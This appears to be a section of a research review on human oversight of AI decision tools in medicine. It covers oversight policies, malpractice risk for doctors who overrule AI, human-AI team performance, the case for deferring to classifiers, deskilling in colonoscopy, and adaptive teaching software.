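In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. He says people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, so the promise of human oversight lets governments adopt flawed algorithms without fixing them. In his view, it also shifts responsibility for mistakes to the people who were supposed to catch them.

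For example, the hospital could truthfully tell patients that a doctor reviews every answer, even though review by the doctor with the first tool lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%. The doctor corrects 6 of the classifier's 20 errors but introduces 10 new ones. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, has a similar concern: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

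One reply is that oversight fails when it lacks the right conditions. Faas and colleagues draw on research that lists several, including knowledge of the system, the power to change what happens, and the ability to stay attentive. The tutors had little power to change what happened, so their experience is weak evidence of what oversight could achieve. Green could answer that few policies guarantee such conditions, and that people sometimes fail even when they have most of them. The physicians who listened to heart sounds could overrule the AI on every recording, but they still changed correct answers to match its mistakes.

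Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. Democracies already do so with officials, for example by limiting their terms and requiring them to justify decisions. On this view, a hospital should assume that its reviewers will miss errors and arrange for somebody to check the reviewers.

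Another objection to Green is that overseers do more than improve accuracy. They can listen to a loan applicant who has already repaid the debt on file, or switch off a system that is clearly broken. This is a good reason to have an appeals process and someone with the authority to stop the system, but a weaker reason to have a person glance at every output.

Green's claim that people often fail at oversight has more support than his claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. To test the second claim, researchers would need to know what governments would have done without the rules, and some might have used the same algorithms with no human involved. His proposed remedy is useful either way. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its oversight plan, then submit both arguments to public review. A trial of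 the doctor's first tool would have exposed the drop in accuracy.

### Malpractice risk for doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor may have the time, skill and authority to reject an AI's answer and still be afraid to do so. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who presented mock jurors with malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the condition than if it had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged it, they sided with the patient 72.9% of the time for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer. Bettelheim does not give the rates for when the AI agreed, so the size of the effect is unclear from the article.

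In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so jurors have some reason to ask why the radiologist ignored the warning. But a jury rarely learns about the warnings a radiologist was right to ignore. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only 10 of the patients have cancer. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 85 of the 90 false alarms and misses one cancer has improved greatly on the AI's flags, but the court hears only about the missed cancer. Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, which suggests that jurors can take some of this context into account.

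Fear of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI against their own judgment. Bernstein worries that they will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. The same fear could undermine some of the designs described earlier. Tools that ask for the doctor's diagnosis first, or that show how colleagues acted on the AI's advice, may leave a written record of every disagreement with the AI. These records could help a doctor who gave a good reason for dismissing a warning, but they could also make doctors reluctant to disagree.

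Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, if doctors have time for it. Other research that Bettelheim cites found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the health systems that adopt it, or regulators.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield would make it legally safer for doctors to overrule the AI only if it covered those who did so. A shield that covered only doctors who followed bad advice would make following the AI even safer and give them less reason to check it. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure has less of a downside, because doctors could use a product's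 error rates to decide whether to trust a warning, and juries could use them to judge that decision later.

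## Trade-offs between ease of use, accuracy, control and skill

Protecting doctors who overrule an AI helps patients only if the doctors are right often enough when they do. With a very accurate AI, patients might be better off if doctors overruled it less. Accuracy, control, ease of use and lasting skill can conflict, and no interface removes every conflict, so someone has to decide how much each goal matters.

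### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

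| People with AI compared with | Hedges' *g* |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but the pair usually did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Pairs did significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions, although the gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing an explanation or a confidence score made no measurable difference.

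Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate. It used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their changes to the AI's answers introduced four more errors than they fixed per 100 reviews. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

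*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 when the unusual ones are left out. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model found no wrong figures in another 30 papers.

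This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People may simply have followed a strong AI more often, as in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed. Giving people and AI different parts of the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. These findings are exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

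### The case for deference

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes what happened with the hotel reviews as *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article argues that people overrule good systems because they want to feel useful, underestimate their accuracy, and trust human judgment more. It cites a study of lung scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI 80%.

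If the AI is more accurate than the doctor and the doctor can't spot its errors, rejecting its answer is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. An interface that encourages the doctor to keep an independent view then leads to fewer correct diagnoses. This argument is hard to dismiss and gets stronger as models improve.

Rearranging the first section's condition for complementary performance shows how well the doctor would have to tell right advice from wrong. With two possible answers, overriding pays only if

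share of wrong answers rejected ÷ share of right answers rejected > number of right answers ÷ number of wrong answers

In the first section, the doctor with the better tool rejected 60% of the classifier's wrong answers and 17.5% of its right ones, a ratio of 3.4. Suppose the classifier improves and the doctor keeps rejecting wrong and right answers at those same rates.

| Classifier's accuracy | Ratio needed | Accuracy with the doctor deciding |
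| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 78% |
| 90% | 9 | 80% |
| 95% | 19 | 81% |
| 99% | 99 | 82% |

Nearly all of the classifier's improvement is lost. A real doctor would probably reject fewer answers over time, but would have to become far more selective to add anything, and even more selective when there are more than two possible diagnoses.

Some reasons for overriding a classifier are much stronger evidence of an error than others. A vague sense that something is off might arise three times as often when the classifier is wrong as when it is right. An old scan showing the same shadow at the same size might turn up 50 times as often when a "cancer" result is wrong as when it is right. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the doctor should ignore the vague feeling but act on the old scan. The doctor can therefore defer to the classifier in most cases and still override it for a good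 reason, and a tool could help by prompting the doctor to state the reason.

### Replies to the case for deference

The best reply is probably that the doctor has private information, in this case the old scan. The classifier never received it, and reading the new scan better won't make up for that. But the old scan helps only if the doctor uses it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing people an AI's reasoning can displace what only they know. If so, a persuasive explanation weakens the main argument for having a person there.

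Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose a classifier's "benign" answers are right 95% of the time, but missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy. The odds against cancer are then 19 to 1, so the doctor should order the biopsy if the reason for doubting the classifier is more than 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9 times as common among patients with cancer as among those without it. Judged by accuracy alone, that doctor would seem to be making things worse. Software could also weight errors by their harm, but somebody would first have to decide how bad each error is, and patients may disagree.

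A third reply is that the classifier's 95% accuracy was measured on past patients. If a new scanner cut its accuracy to 70%, the ratio needed would fall to 2.3, and the doctor with the better tool would raise accuracy to about 76%. This reply is weaker than it seems, because the gain depends on the doctor still rejecting wrong answers at the old rate, and the physicians who listened to heart sounds mostly failed to notice an AI that had become useless. The possible drop in accuracy is a better reason for hospitals to track the classifier's accuracy than for every doctor to second-guess every answer.

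Accountability is another reason to keep people involved in decisions. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues consider it reasonable to compare people using AI with people working alone, and by that standard AI usually helps. A patient may also want someone who can explain and answer for the decision. But a doctor could answer for a decision to follow a well-tested classifier, so accountability doesn't require the doctor to override it often.

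In-Mind suggests that the AI decide alone when it is confident and the person tends to struggle with similar cases, and refer the rest to the person. It doesn't recommend removing people entirely, because that would cap performance at the AI's level. This division would spare the doctor many hopeless disagreements, but the doctor would lose control over the cases the AI keeps, and nobody would review the errors it made with high confidence.

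### Ease of use

Designs that require people to think usually take longer to use. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, exploring the evidence without a recommendation took about 20 seconds longer than reading a recommendation. For a doctor with 100 scans, the same difference would add more than half an hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the doctor would do with the time, such as seeing another patient.

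People's preferences are a poor guide to which designs help them. Reviewers of AI-written plans preferred the what-if question to the question about assumptions, which was more effective, and chatbot designers liked a chart that made no measurable difference to what they built. Discomfort is also a poor guide, as the tiring interactive dashboards showed. A direct test would be to let people choose between designs and then measure what they lost by their choice, both at the time and later.

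*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. It had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again, and it varied what each request cost. People seem to have asked for more help when it cost less, though this could be chance. Those who never asked improved substantially between the first and last rounds. Those who did ask scored higher with the AI than they later did alone. But people chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have been learning more slowly anyway.

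Randomised experiments avoid that problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, in which about ten minutes of AI help left people worse at solving problems unaided and quicker to give up. In the first trial, 354 people worked on fractions. One group had an assistant that could give them each answer immediately, while the comparison group did the same problems alone. Pay didn't depend on getting answers right and mistakes carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as giving up. With so little at stake, some people may have skipped problems just because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, whereas a doctor with a patient waiting would have more reason to persist.

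### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

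The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so something else may have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possibilities. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections, and two of them seem weaker than they first appear:

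- The patients differed before and after. But the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men were more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have pushed detection up.
- The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. But it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about a fifth, much like the main result. The study was just less able to tell such a drop from chance.

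A third, more reassuring objection is that the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). These are rare, though, so the study could have missed a considerable change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

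| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was significant. Neither group's results differed measurably before and after they had the AI, and the confidence intervals for both groups exclude a decline as large as the Polish one. A smaller decline could still have gone unnoticed, particularly because some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

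Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both studies' results could therefore be right if working with AI makes doctors look less carefully but the habit fades after they stop using it. This effect would matter more for a hospital where AI is sometimes unavailable than for one that gives it up.

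Neither study can quite settle whether doctors lost skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect this way:

effect on skill = unaided performance after using the AI − unaided performance at the same time had the person never used it

One negative result of using AI is deskilling. The Norwegian trainees' scores didn't fall over those two years, but the trainees might have improved even more without AI. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar doctors who never used it.

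An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether lost skill matters if the AI finds more cancers overall, but also raised the worry that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if left unsupervised. The override calculation gives another reason to care about lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI agents erodes the skill needed to supervise them. If the same is true here, deferring to the AI can cause the lack of skill that then justifies deferring to it.

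### Help that leaves people better at the task

Learners may lose more than experienced doctors because they haven't yet acquired the skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. In a later exam where nobody had AI help, scores were lower among students whose practice sessions had included a chatbot with no limits on what it would answer than among those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

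The trial with Chinese medical students described earlier, a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues, suggests that the right kind of AI help can teach students more than no AI help. Students who had started with reasoning prompts did best a week later, and those who had worked without AI did worst. Bihorac, who teaches medicine, was struck that leaving students alone with hard cases taught them no more than giving them the answer. One test case can't establish that ranking, but it gives reason to doubt that keeping AI away from students is enough to build their judgment.

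### Software that learns when to help

If answers help with the current case and questions help people learn, software could switch between them. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system for choosing which exercise to prescribe. It uses reinforcement learning, a way of finding by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward.

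| Part of the method | What it was in the experiments |
| --- | --- |
| State | How uncertain the AI is, the person's need for cognition, and other facts about the situation |
| Action | A recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help |
| Reward | A right decision now, right answers on later test questions, or a mix |

The software estimates a value, *Q*, for each action *a* in each state *s*. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, it is

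*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected reward now + expected value of the best action in the next state

The second term lets an action score well if it leaves the person better prepared for the next case, even if it does little for the current one. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded what happened. The software then repeatedly adjusted its estimates to fit these records. "Offline" means that it learned only from the records. This is safer than experimenting on people while they make real decisions, but what the software learned may not apply in a different setting.

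Buçinca and colleagues tested the resulting policies, the rules for what help to give and when, in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people made more accurate decisions with policies trained for accuracy than with any other kind of support, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. Policies trained for learning were much less successful. They produced significantly more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition.

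The researchers think this was partly because the learning signal was weak and partly because none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people much, which left the algorithm without a reliably good option to choose. The records also showed that people low in need for cognition rarely ask for help when it is available on request, so that design may amount to no help for them.

An adaptive system takes some control away from its users. If it hides the classifier's answer when the classifier's confidence is low, the doctor can't choose to see that answer, and may start to read its absence as a warning. The system also needs a profile of the doctor's habits and motivation, which an employer might want to use for other purposes.

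### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

Most explanations justify the AI's answer without taking into account what the reader thinks. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), the software first predicts what a person would probably choose, then explains how the AI's choice differs from the predicted one.

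For the lung scan, an ordinary explanation might list the features that suggest an old scar. If the software predicts that the doctor will say "cancer" because the shadow is large, the new kind of explanation would say that size does suggest cancer but the calcium deposits make a scar more likely, so the doctor learns which rule of thumb failed and why.

In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later unaided decisions more than ordinary ones did, without reducing their accuracy when they used the AI. That is a better result for learning than the adaptive policies achieved. But the method depends on guessing people's mistakes correctly, and it could do particular harm when the AI is wrong, because the doctor would then see an argument against the reason that could have led to the right answer.

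### Who sets the reward

Before software can balance accuracy against skill, somebody has to say how much each is worth. Suppose that showing the answer makes a trainee right on 80% of today's cases and on 60% of later cases without help. An explanation alone gives 70% today and 75% later. If later skill has a weight of *w* and today's accuracy a weight of 1 − *w*, showing the answer is better when

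80(1 − *w*) + 60*w* > 70(1 − *w*) + 75*w*

This holds as long as *w* is below 0.4. If one designer set it at 0.3 and another at 0.5, their systems would treat the same trainee in opposite ways, and nothing on the trainee's screen would explain the difference.

Designers will tend to favour accuracy over skill by default, because software can record a right answer immediately, while measuring learning takes later tests that somebody has to organise and pay for. Vendors can even more easily measure how often people accept the advice or how highly they rate the product, but training on those measures risks the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

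The people affected also want different things. The trainee may want to learn, the hospital may want more scans read per hour, and today's patient wants the right diagnosis. In the example, choosing the explanation means that 10 fewer of every 100 current patients get a correct answer, for the benefit of later patients, and nobody has asked the current patients whether they agree. Hospitals should at least let doctors see and challenge the weights. They can also avoid part of the conflict by training people on old scans with known diagnoses, where a wrong answer harms nobody.
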